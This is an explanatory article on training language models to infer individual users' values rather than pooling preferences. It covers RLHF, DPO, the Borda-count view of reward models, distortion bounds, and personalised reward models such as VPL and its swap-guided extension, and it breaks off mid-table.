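# Training language models to infer each user's values instead of averaging over users

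## How assistants learn from preferences, and what it means to infer one user's values

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models trained partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. The standard method pools those judgements into a single measure of answer quality, regardless of who made them. This works well where people agree, but less well where one person wants two sentences and another wants two pages, or where one reader finds a cautious answer responsible and another finds it evasive. More recently, researchers have trained models to estimate what a particular user values, from a few of that user's choices or from the conversation itself, and to answer accordingly without a new training run for each person.

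### Training on comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which is untuned, named George W. Bush and then went on to governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences.

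Part of that further training uses preference comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers collect comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer.

Later work builds on the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of a further 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so this stage produced many times more comparisons than prompts.

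To learn from such records, researchers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a number, its reward, and takes the chance that a person prefers response A to response B to be the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to the reward of every response changes no prediction. The formula also allows for inconsistency, since a person will sometimes pick the response with the lower reward. When many people's choices go into one such formula, it treats disagreements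 between people as the same kind of inconsistency.

To build the reward model, developers replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single score. For each comparison, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). This loss is about 0.13 if the preferred response already scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, which produces a larger correction.

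In the last stage the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Pushed too hard, it produces text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

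maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here y is a response, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for responses differ, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people ...". The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were mostly judging answers to other people's prompts, so they had to guess what the customer had wanted.

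Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut that removes the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins from the fact that the penalised objective above has a known solution: the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities:

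r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The extra term is expensive to compute, because it involves a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)]), for A preferred to B

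Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The implied chance that a person prefers A is then 80% if β is 1, but only 53% if β is 0.1. At the lower β, the loss keeps pushing the probabilities of A and B further apart.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. According to Lambert, developers have since used DPO or its variants in many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct. Leading assistants in 2026 go through many more rounds of training than InstructGPT did, and preference training is now used alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Like RLHF, standard DPO still assumes that everybody shares one reward.

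### What it means to infer a user's values

Personalised methods make the reward depend on the user as well as the prompt and response, so r(x, y, u) is the reward of response y to prompt x for user u. In this field, inferring a user's values means estimating r(x, y, u) from evidence about u, such as earlier choices, a written description or the conversation so far. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies, with one reward function per person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) writes the personal reward as a function of a reference set of the user's past comparisons and tests it on a separate set. Developers can then use the estimated reward to train a language model or to pick the best of several candidate answers.

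Most of these estimates fall short of what the word "values" implies. A preference may be temporary, as when someone in a hurry picks the shorter answer. A value is something a person cares about across many situations, such as understanding the reasons for advice before acting on it. A demographic attribute such as age or country may correlate with preferences or values but doesn't determine either. The 2024 paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* distinguishes values, which are what people really care about, from preferences, which depend on their current understanding of the options. A patient who discovers that a brief answer left out a drug interaction may ask for the long version next time, even though what they care about hasn't changed.

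Some researchers think the field has never clearly separated preferences from values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls approaches that define values in terms of preferences "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticizes current training for treating preferences, and the values that shape them, as uniform across people and fixed over time. Estimating r(x, y, u) allows for differences between people but doesn't by itself account for change over time, and Lambert points out that a person's preferences can shift even while they label a long run of examples.

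*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper, offers the best reply to the concern that preferences are unstable. It argues that communication style, expertise and interests are fairly stable, while urgency and tolerance for risk vary with the situation, as they should, and that a good system would treat the two kinds differently. That seems right, but telling them apart requires observing the same person on several occasions, and most experiments record choices from only one.

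In *FSPO*, one of the more thorough studies, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people, collected some of their choices between pairs of answers, and then asked them to judge personalised answers to new questions, with no follow-up over time. The researchers deliberately left value-based personalisation out of their main experiments in favour of recommendation-style questions on topics such as travel, though they also ran a check on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences that covers value-laden topics. For training they used simulated users, which were language models told to play a person with a given description. They generated 30 different personas for each combination of age, region and gender, which illustrates how little those attributes determine about a person. Results of this kind show that a model can predict more choices of a similar sort, but not whether it has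 found anything lasting about the user.

One alternative to inferring users' values is to ask users to write instructions. They can read and correct an instruction, whereas a wrong inference may go unnoticed. But users then have to know what they want and be able to put it into words, and Lambert describes individual preferences as often inexpressible. For example, someone who always picks the fuller explanation may never have thought to ask for it.

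The other alternative is to train a separate model for each person. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Adapts to Any* why this fails with realistic amounts of data. Each user supplies only a handful of comparisons, so a separate model overfits to them and predicts the user's next choices badly. A new user has supplied none, so there is nothing to train on. The methods covered here share almost everything across users and vary only a small part for each user.

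Deployed assistants mostly personalise by putting information about the user into the prompt. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reproduces system prompts that supply stored facts and preferences and instruct the model to apply them without being asked. Much of this information is already inferred. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users and found that users had not explicitly requested 96% of them.

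### An example with two kinds of user

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users want short answers and 20% want detailed ones. The assistant shows a new user a short and a detailed answer to the same question. A "detailed" user picks the detailed answer 90% of the time. A "short" user picks it 20% of the time, perhaps because some questions need a longer answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the detailed answer's reward is about 2.2 higher than the short answer's for a "detailed" user and about 1.4 lower for a "short" user.

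Before the new user has chosen anything, the probability that she is a "detailed" user is 0.20. She picks the detailed answer. Bayes' rule compares how often that choice comes from a "detailed" user with how often it comes from anybody:

P("detailed" user, given one detailed choice) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

Her first choice raises the probability that she prefers detailed answers from below 50% to slightly above it. Each further detailed choice multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, so the probability reaches about 84% after two choices and 96% after three. The probability that she will pick the detailed answer next time rises from 34% before any choices to 87% after three.

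A short choice shifts the odds more than a detailed one does. "Detailed" users rarely pick the short answer, so a short choice divides the odds that the user is "detailed" by eight. One short choice after three detailed ones lowers the probability to about 0.74.

The calculation assumes that her type is fixed and that each choice is independent evidence about it. If she made all three choices on the night before an exam, they are closer to one observation than to three, so 0.96 overstates how confident we should be about what she will want next week.

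### Users as tasks

The calculation needed three figures: the share of "detailed" users and the rate at which each group picks the detailed answer. These figures describe a population and cannot come from one user, so a model has to learn them, or something that serves the same purpose, from other people.

Researchers therefore use meta-learning, which means training a model across many tasks so that it can learn a new task from only a few examples. Cai and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both treat each user as a task. For each person in the training data, they show the model a few of that person's choices, called the support set, and train it to predict other choices by the same person that it hasn't been shown. Over many users, this training favours whatever way of using a support set best predicts the rest of a person's choices. In the example above, a model that trained well on thousands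 of such users would learn to treat a detailed choice as multiplying the odds by roughly 4.5, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

The method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) needs only several comparisons from the same annotator, with no personal details. Ordinary preference datasets can meet this requirement if they record who made each choice.

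A held-out user is someone whose data was not used in training. At test time, this user supplies a support set, and the model must predict their choices outside it. In an early test on new people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training data. Because the test used no support sets, it measured how well one shared reward fits new people, not whether a model can adjust to them. Predicting a held-out user's choices from a support set is a harder test than predicting how users in the training data will answer new questions.

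## What one pooled reward model learns when users disagree

InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with one another on about a quarter of comparisons, but its reward model had no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or safety. They proved what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns when hidden context affects the choices it is trained on.

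### Reward training as a vote

The model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

Borda(a) = average, over the other responses b, of P(a random person prefers a to b)

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, random pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The proof looks at what happens when training has reduced the loss as far as it can. Raising one response's reward slightly changes the loss in proportion to the gap between the win rate that the model predicts for that response and its win rate in the data. At the minimum this gap must be zero, so for every response a:

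average, over b, of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Borda(a)

The left side increases with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count also has a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that a single set of rewards had generated all the choices. The equation also holds when people disagree and no single set of rewards fits everybody.

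Suppose an assistant can give a short, a medium or a detailed answer. Of its users, 55% prefer them in that order, while the other 45% like the medium answer best, then the detailed one, then the short one. The short answer is preferred to each of the others by 55% of users, so its Borda count is 0.55. The medium answer is preferred to the short one by 45% of users and to the detailed one by everybody, so its count is about 0.73. The rewards that best fit these choices are about 0.53 for medium, 0 for short and −0.99 for detailed. They imply that 63% of users prefer medium to short, when the true figure is 45%.

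If the developers had left out the detailed answer, the short answer would have ranked above the medium one. The ranking of two responses therefore depends partly on which others the developers sampled. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. They also note that Borda count tends to select compromises that few people strongly oppose, which critics of the rule regard as a bias towards blandness.

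### When a minority cares much more

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company that builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Some answers describe the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

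The same can happen with the assistant whose users are 80% "short" and 20% "detailed". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose users now always pick the answer they prefer. The short answer wins 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward lead of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Reinforcement learning can turn that modest lead into near-certainty. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the penalty strength β is 1, the trained model gives the short answer 80% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the short answer become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

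Whether that outcome is good depends on each answer's utility, meaning how much it is worth to the people who want it. Suppose a short answer is worth 0.1 to a "short" user, a detailed answer is worth 1 to a "detailed" user, and the wrong kind of answer is worth nothing to either.

| What the assistant gives | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Short answers to everyone (the pooled choice) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
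| Detailed answers to everyone | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |
| Each user's preferred answer | 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 |

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. If the detailed answer were worth only 0.05 to the minority, everyone would make the same choices, but the short answer would be the better one to give everyone, with an average utility of 0.08 against 0.01. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank responses by average utility without access to the hidden context.

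A pooled reward model ranks responses correctly, in order of average utility, when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response, independently of the others. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because information about the grant matters a lot to some students and hardly at all to the rest.

### How much average utility a single policy can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how bad this can get. A policy is a model's set of probabilities for giving each response. For any population of users, they divide the average utility of the best single policy by the average utility of the policy that training produces. In the example above, this ratio is 0.20/0.08, or 2.5. A method's distortion is the highest such ratio over all possible populations, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

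In their analysis utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users choose with some randomness:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(η × (u(A) − u(B)))

The number η is the Bradley–Terry temperature, but raising it reduces randomness, unlike raising a physical temperature. If users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6.

The randomness in people's choices is useful because it reflects how much they care. When η is low, doubling the utility gap roughly doubles how far the choice probability is from 50%, so averaging people's choices is close to averaging their utilities. When η is high, almost any gap produces a near-certain choice. At η = 4.6, a gap of 0.5 gives a 91% chance of picking the better response, and a gap of 1 gives 99%.

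Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison. They imagine a small minority for whom one special response is worth 1 and the rest nothing. For the majority, the special response is worth nothing and each of the others is worth slightly more than nothing. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half its comparisons against every other. The data then contain no clue about which response is special, and a training method can only guess. With many responses to guess among, the distortion is at least:

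(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This is about 2.34 when η is 4.6 and grows roughly as η/2.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It uses no reward model and treats training as a game between two policies, each of which scores when people prefer its response. The method looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse.

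| Method | Distortion if the model may drift freely from its starting point | Distortion if it must stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about η/2 | at least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | about η/2 | about η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about η, at most of order η² | can grow exponentially with η |

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model. In Gölz and colleagues' constructed example, almost every comparison involves a response that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model scores two other responses mainly by how often users prefer each to that one, and ranks them in the wrong order. The trained model must stay close to the starting model, so it has to choose between those two. If developers also pick the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

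Developers who collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses avoid this mismatch, and the 2025 analysis left RLHF's distortion in that case largely open. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, re-examined the exponential result for RLHF with clipped rewards. In the subtitle, they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Ordinary RLHF therefore probably harms average utility less than the exponential bound suggests, though it still can't recover information that the comparisons lack.

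Collecting more than one comparison from each person can help distinguish disagreement from indifference. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how utilities depend on a response's features, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. One comparison per person is not enough, because an indifferent population and one split between two strong opposing views can produce identical data. In practice, separating disagreement from noise takes more evidence than these idealised results suggest.

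All of these bounds use the best single policy as the benchmark. In the running example, that policy gives everyone the detailed answer and averages 0.20, so even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 could fall short of the 0.28 available from adapting to each user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a simpler case. Two equally common types of user each value a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Every single policy averages 0.5, while a policy that knows each user's type averages 1. Measured against the best single policy, the policy that knows types has a distortion of 0.5, which is lower than the supposedly perfect value of 1.

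Brodkey and colleagues also developed a training method that gives different responses to different groups, using group memberships that the assistant can observe, for example from account settings. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But they proved that the worst-case limit for a single policy still applies if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, so adaptation can help only to the extent that the assistant has useful evidence about the user.

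### Better ways to pool

One defence of pooling is that developers could replace Borda count with a better voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between the alternatives and social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

Nash learning has the strongest theoretical support. When a majority prefers one response to each of the others, Nash learning always chooses it. In the three-answer example, it would choose the short answer, while Borda count chooses the medium one. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, where most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. No single reward can represent a cycle, but Nash learning spreads its probability across the responses involved. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the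 number of annotators grows, if their preferences have no particular structure.

However, Nash learning doesn't help the "detailed" users. The short answer wins 80% of comparisons, so the method gives it to everyone and average utility stays at 0.08. The distortion guarantee doesn't apply, because deterministic choices correspond to an infinite η.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim instead to help whichever group fares worst. Their method sorts users into clusters by repeating two steps: it assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it. Reinforcement learning then trains one language model to raise the reward of the worst-off cluster.

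Chakraborty and colleagues simulated two groups of users with GPT-4 and found that an ordinary reward model served the smaller group poorly. Its accuracy on one group's choices fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42% when the other group was ten times larger. By the minority's standards, a language model trained on the unequal pool beat its starting model only 45% of the time, compared with 60% for one trained with MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF also gave slightly better results for the majority.

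Everybody can gain in this way only if the groups' wishes are compatible. In a smaller test on film reviews, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text, and MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both. But an answer can't be both short and detailed. In the running example, the method would give the detailed answer about one time in eleven if we ignore the penalty for drift, and each group would average about 0.09. This is more equal than 0.1 for one group and nothing for the other, but it is less than half the average from giving everyone the detailed answer.

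The method also needs to compare rewards between groups, but preference comparisons can't determine where each group's reward scale should start, because only the gaps between a group's rewards affect its predicted choices. A different starting point can change which group the method treats as worst off.

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps a single reward model but has it output a range of possible utilities for each response. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a spread s, and the chance of preferring A to B becomes:

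P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

A large spread indicates that something missing from the data is influencing people's choices. To test this, the researchers used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated utility for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness half, but 53% for a model trained on both.

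Using the range of utilities can also make a system more cautious. The researchers collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both halves of the data scored the harmful response higher in 25% of the pairs. With another version of the method, they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, and the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. Avoiding responses that divide raters makes sense when they disagree about harm, but on matters of taste it could favour answers that nobody minds over answers that some people would love. The method also doesn't identify which side of a disagreement a given user is on.

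Developers can also change whose judgements they pool, for example by training on a more diverse population, as the PRISM-X study did. With a broader pool, the average should represent more people, but everyone still gets the same policy.

### When one standard is enough, or better

On many tasks, users mostly want the same thing, such as code that runs or a correct sum. Halpern and colleagues note that pooled methods have worked well where raters largely agree. In these cases, everyone's comparisons help estimate the same reward, which avoids the overfitting that comes with a separate model for each person.

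Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous one wrong. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can restore agreement with unanimous preferences. The problem comes from the form of the reward model, so adding information about users would not necessarily remove it.

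Another defence of pooling concerns legitimacy. If an assistant follows the same standards with everybody, users know what to expect, and an auditor who tests it learns how it treats people in general. An assistant that relies on an inferred profile can treat two people differently without either of them knowing. A single policy also makes it easier for the public to debate how assistants should behave.

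One can also argue against giving more weight to those who care most. The utility calculation favours the minority because its members value their preferred answer ten times as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Weighting stronger preferences more heavily would also encourage people to exaggerate how much they care, although Borda count already gives raters some incentive to misreport their preferences.

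### Gârbacea's case for personalised learning

Gârbacea argues that the field should stop treating a pooled reward as the goal. In her view, training on averages serves an average user who may not exist, and the disagreement that developers treat as noise often reflects real differences in what people find helpful. Someone whose preferences on formality, length and tone are all in the minority gets an assistant that is wrong for them in all three respects. She also points out that a few thousand annotators, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, shape assistants for billions of people.

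She answers the objection that current assistants are good enough by saying that satisfied users have never seen the personalised alternative, and that high average satisfaction can hide a poorly served minority. The Pell Grant example supports the point about the minority. The point about satisfied users is harder to assess, since it would apply to almost any product that people say they like.

She makes two claims about the harm, and they don't fit together as well. The first is that pooling suppresses minorities, so if 60% of annotators prefer directness, the 40% who want caveats lose out. The second is that pooled answers "partially satisfy everyone while fully satisfying no one". Only the first holds in the two-answer example, where 80% of users get exactly what they want. Something closer to the second can happen when a compromise is available, as when Borda count selected the medium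 answer even though a 55% majority preferred another. Which harm occurs depends on the available responses and how preferences are distributed.

Her strongest claim is that personalisation is "a genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. The example supports this if we assume perfect knowledge of each user, since "short" users still get 0.1 while "detailed" users go from 0 to 1. She also cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, but an average gain doesn't show that nobody lost.

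Assistants have to infer preferences, and some inferences will be wrong. Suppose choices are as noisy as in the earlier Bayesian example, where "detailed" users pick the detailed answer 90% of the time and "short" users pick it 20% of the time. An assistant that switches to detailed answers after a user picks one would correctly switch 18% of all users. It would wrongly switch another 16%, who prefer short answers and would have received them from the pooled model. Average utility would rise from 0.08 to about 0.24, but a "short" user's expected utility would fall from 0.1 to 0.08.

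Waiting for three detailed choices in a row would reduce the share of "short" users who lose out to 0.8%, provided their choices are independent, but it would leave 27% of "detailed" users with short answers. Personalisation can therefore raise average utility greatly without being a Pareto improvement. Gârbacea herself lists other possible harms, including loss of privacy, manipulation and filter bubbles, and proposes safety limits to address them. Her case would be stronger if she claimed only that the gains would usually outweigh the losses.

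She also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet four conditions at once: it always produces a consistent order, it respects unanimous preferences, it doesn't make one person a dictator, and it ranks any two options without regard to how people rank the others. Borda count fails the last condition, which is why adding the detailed answer reversed the order of the other two.

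Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't formally apply to RLHF, because it concerns rankings of discrete options, while RLHF fits continuous rewards to probabilistic choices. She uses it to support the weaker claim that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral about values. That claim is correct, and the running example supports it more directly, since Borda count, MaxMin-RLHF and maximising average utility each lead to a different policy for the same users. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, likewise describe training losses as implicit rules for combining preferences.

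Gârbacea's conclusion goes further and refers to "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation", which Arrow's theorem doesn't establish. A developer who knew how much each response was worth to each person, on a common scale, could maximise average utility and satisfy all four conditions in a form adapted to utilities. But comparisons don't reveal those amounts. Personalisation also doesn't remove the need for collective decisions. Gârbacea wants factual accuracy and protections for third parties to remain the same for every user, so people who disagree about those standards would still have to settle on one version.

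## Reward models that represent each user as a set of numbers

A pooled reward model gives an answer the same score whether the user prefers short answers or detailed ones. One remedy is to also give the model a user vector z, a list of numbers that represents one user's preferences, so that the reward becomes r(x, y, z). The methods differ mainly in how they obtain z. A neural network can compute it from the user's choices, a regression can fit it as a set of weights, or the developers can train and store a vector for each existing user.

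### Computing the vector from a user's choices

Poddar and colleagues' method, variational preference learning (VPL), has an encoder that turns one user's labelled pairs into a user vector and a reward model that uses that vector to score new responses. Many later papers extend VPL or use it as a baseline.

In the language version, a pre-trained language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. For each of the user's comparisons, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and another layer merges the results from all the comparisons. The encoder then outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the user vector, which together define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over possible vectors. To score a new response, the system draws a vector z from this distribution, attaches it to the response's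 embedding and passes both through another small network.

The encoder outputs a distribution because a few choices usually fit several kinds of user. In the earlier example, the probability of a "detailed" user was only 53% after one detailed choice, and a single best guess would not show this uncertainty.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each user's choices, averaged over every possible z. That average is too expensive to compute, so Poddar and colleagues maximise a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm:

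average over users of [ average over z drawn from q of log P(user's choice | z) − β · KL(q, p) ]

Here q is the encoder's distribution for the user, and p is the prior, the distribution the method assumes before seeing any choices. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. It is high when z carries the information the reward model needs to predict this user's choices.

The second term penalizes the encoder for moving away from the prior, weighted by β (a different β from the one in RLHF and DPO). Suppose the prior for one number in the vector has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An encoder that outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 then receives a penalty of about 2.3β, while one that repeats the prior receives none. The vector should therefore become distinctive only where the user's choices support it.

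With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to show the encoder several different samples of the same user's choices for each comparison it was learning to predict.

### Reward scales and informative questions

If a user chooses consistently, their comparisons reveal little about how large the reward gaps should be. A gap of 10 already implies that the user will pick the higher-reward response more than 99.99% of the time, so a gap of 100 fits the data almost equally well. As a result, VPL's rewards can be far larger for one user vector than for another. If developers then train one policy for all users, the users with large rewards dominate the training.

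Poddar and colleagues' solution is to replace each reward with the response's Borda count for that user, which always lies between 0 and 1:

r′(y, z) = average, over other responses b, of P(y preferred to b | z)

In a simulated maze where different users wanted an agent to reach different places, this rescaling led to a higher success rate than raw rewards or two other rescaling methods. It puts all users on the same scale by convention and does not show who cares more about the outcome.

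The encoder's distribution can also help developers decide what to ask a new user. Answers to a question that everybody answers the same way provide no information about z. Poddar and colleagues look for the set of questions whose answers have the highest mutual information with z, so that the answers should narrow the distribution most on average. They sample candidate sets of two to eight comparisons, run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (four patterns for two comparisons, 256 for eight) and keep the best set. They search once, after training, so every new user gets the same questionnaire. In simulated control tasks, policies based on the chosen questions performed as well as policies based on twice as many random ones. Poddar and colleagues tested neither the rescaling nor the choice of questions on language models.

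### How few kinds of user the language tests had

The language experiments measured only how well the reward model predicted choices, and the "users" were rules for labelling pairs. The Pets dataset had two types of user. Both liked birds best and rabbits least, but they ranked dogs and cats in opposite orders. The support set contained one to four comparisons between dogs and cats, so a single choice was enough to identify the user's type.

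The harder tests used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 has scored responses on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In the two-type version, one type always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. The four-type version had one type for each quality. These are the accuracies with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019:

| Test | Pooled reward model | VPL |
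|---|---|---|
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 50% | 75% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53% | 61% |

The 50% follows from the design, because Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two types of user disagreed, so any fixed answer suits only one type. VPL's advantage was much smaller with four types than with two. Poddar and colleagues also simulated 100 users in a robotics task, each with a ranking of five places to put a bowl, but such rankings are much easier to represent than preferences about free text.

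VPL still beat the pooled model after the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels in the support set. It matched the pooled model when they flipped half, because the labels then carry no information about the user. When the data contained only one type of user, the two models were equally accurate, at about 77%.

For the UltraFeedback experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the second term of the objective. Training then does not encourage the distribution to stay wide when there is little evidence, so its spread may be a poor guide to what the system should ask next.

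### When the reward model ignores the user vector

A reward model can predict many choices from the text of the responses alone. Early in training, the user vector is mostly noise, and the reward model may learn to ignore it. Encoding information about the user then doesn't improve predictions, and the encoder can avoid the KL penalty by outputting the prior for every user. Statisticians call this posterior collapse. The system still accepts a support set, but it behaves like a pooled model.

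In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this happens often. They detected it by measuring the share of numbers in the user vector that vary noticeably from one user to another. On the four-type UltraFeedback data, this share was zero for VPL with both of the Llama 3 models and all three values of β they tried. VPL's accuracy was about 57%, the same as the pooled model's.

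The KL penalty can't fully explain the collapse, because on the two-type data VPL collapsed at the lowest β but not at a β ten times higher. A vector that varies between users also doesn't guarantee better predictions. At the higher β, around 90% of the vector's numbers varied between users, but VPL predicted choices no better than the pooled model.

Kim and Kim's remedy came from a simple experiment. They took a user's comparisons, swapped the chosen and rejected response in every pair, and ran the encoder on both versions. Where VPL had learned to tell users apart, the mean of the vector changed sign and the spread stayed the same. Where it had collapsed, neither changed. Their method, swap-guided preference learning, trains the encoder to produce this mirror image by adding a loss:

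½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the mean, ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, and η, set to 0.1, is the weight on the second part. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss is zero when the means are opposite and the variances match. An encoder that ignores its input produces identical means and receives the full penalty on the first part.

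The second change lets the distribution take shapes more complicated than a Gaussian. After drawing a vector, the system shifts and stretches it twice, using extra information from the encoder. It splits this information into a part that changes sign under the swap, which sets the shift, and a part that stays the same, which sets the stretch. The third change uses the user vector to rescale the response's embedding instead of attaching the vector to it, so a clear preference can affect the reward more than a doubtful one.

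| Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B | Pooled | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
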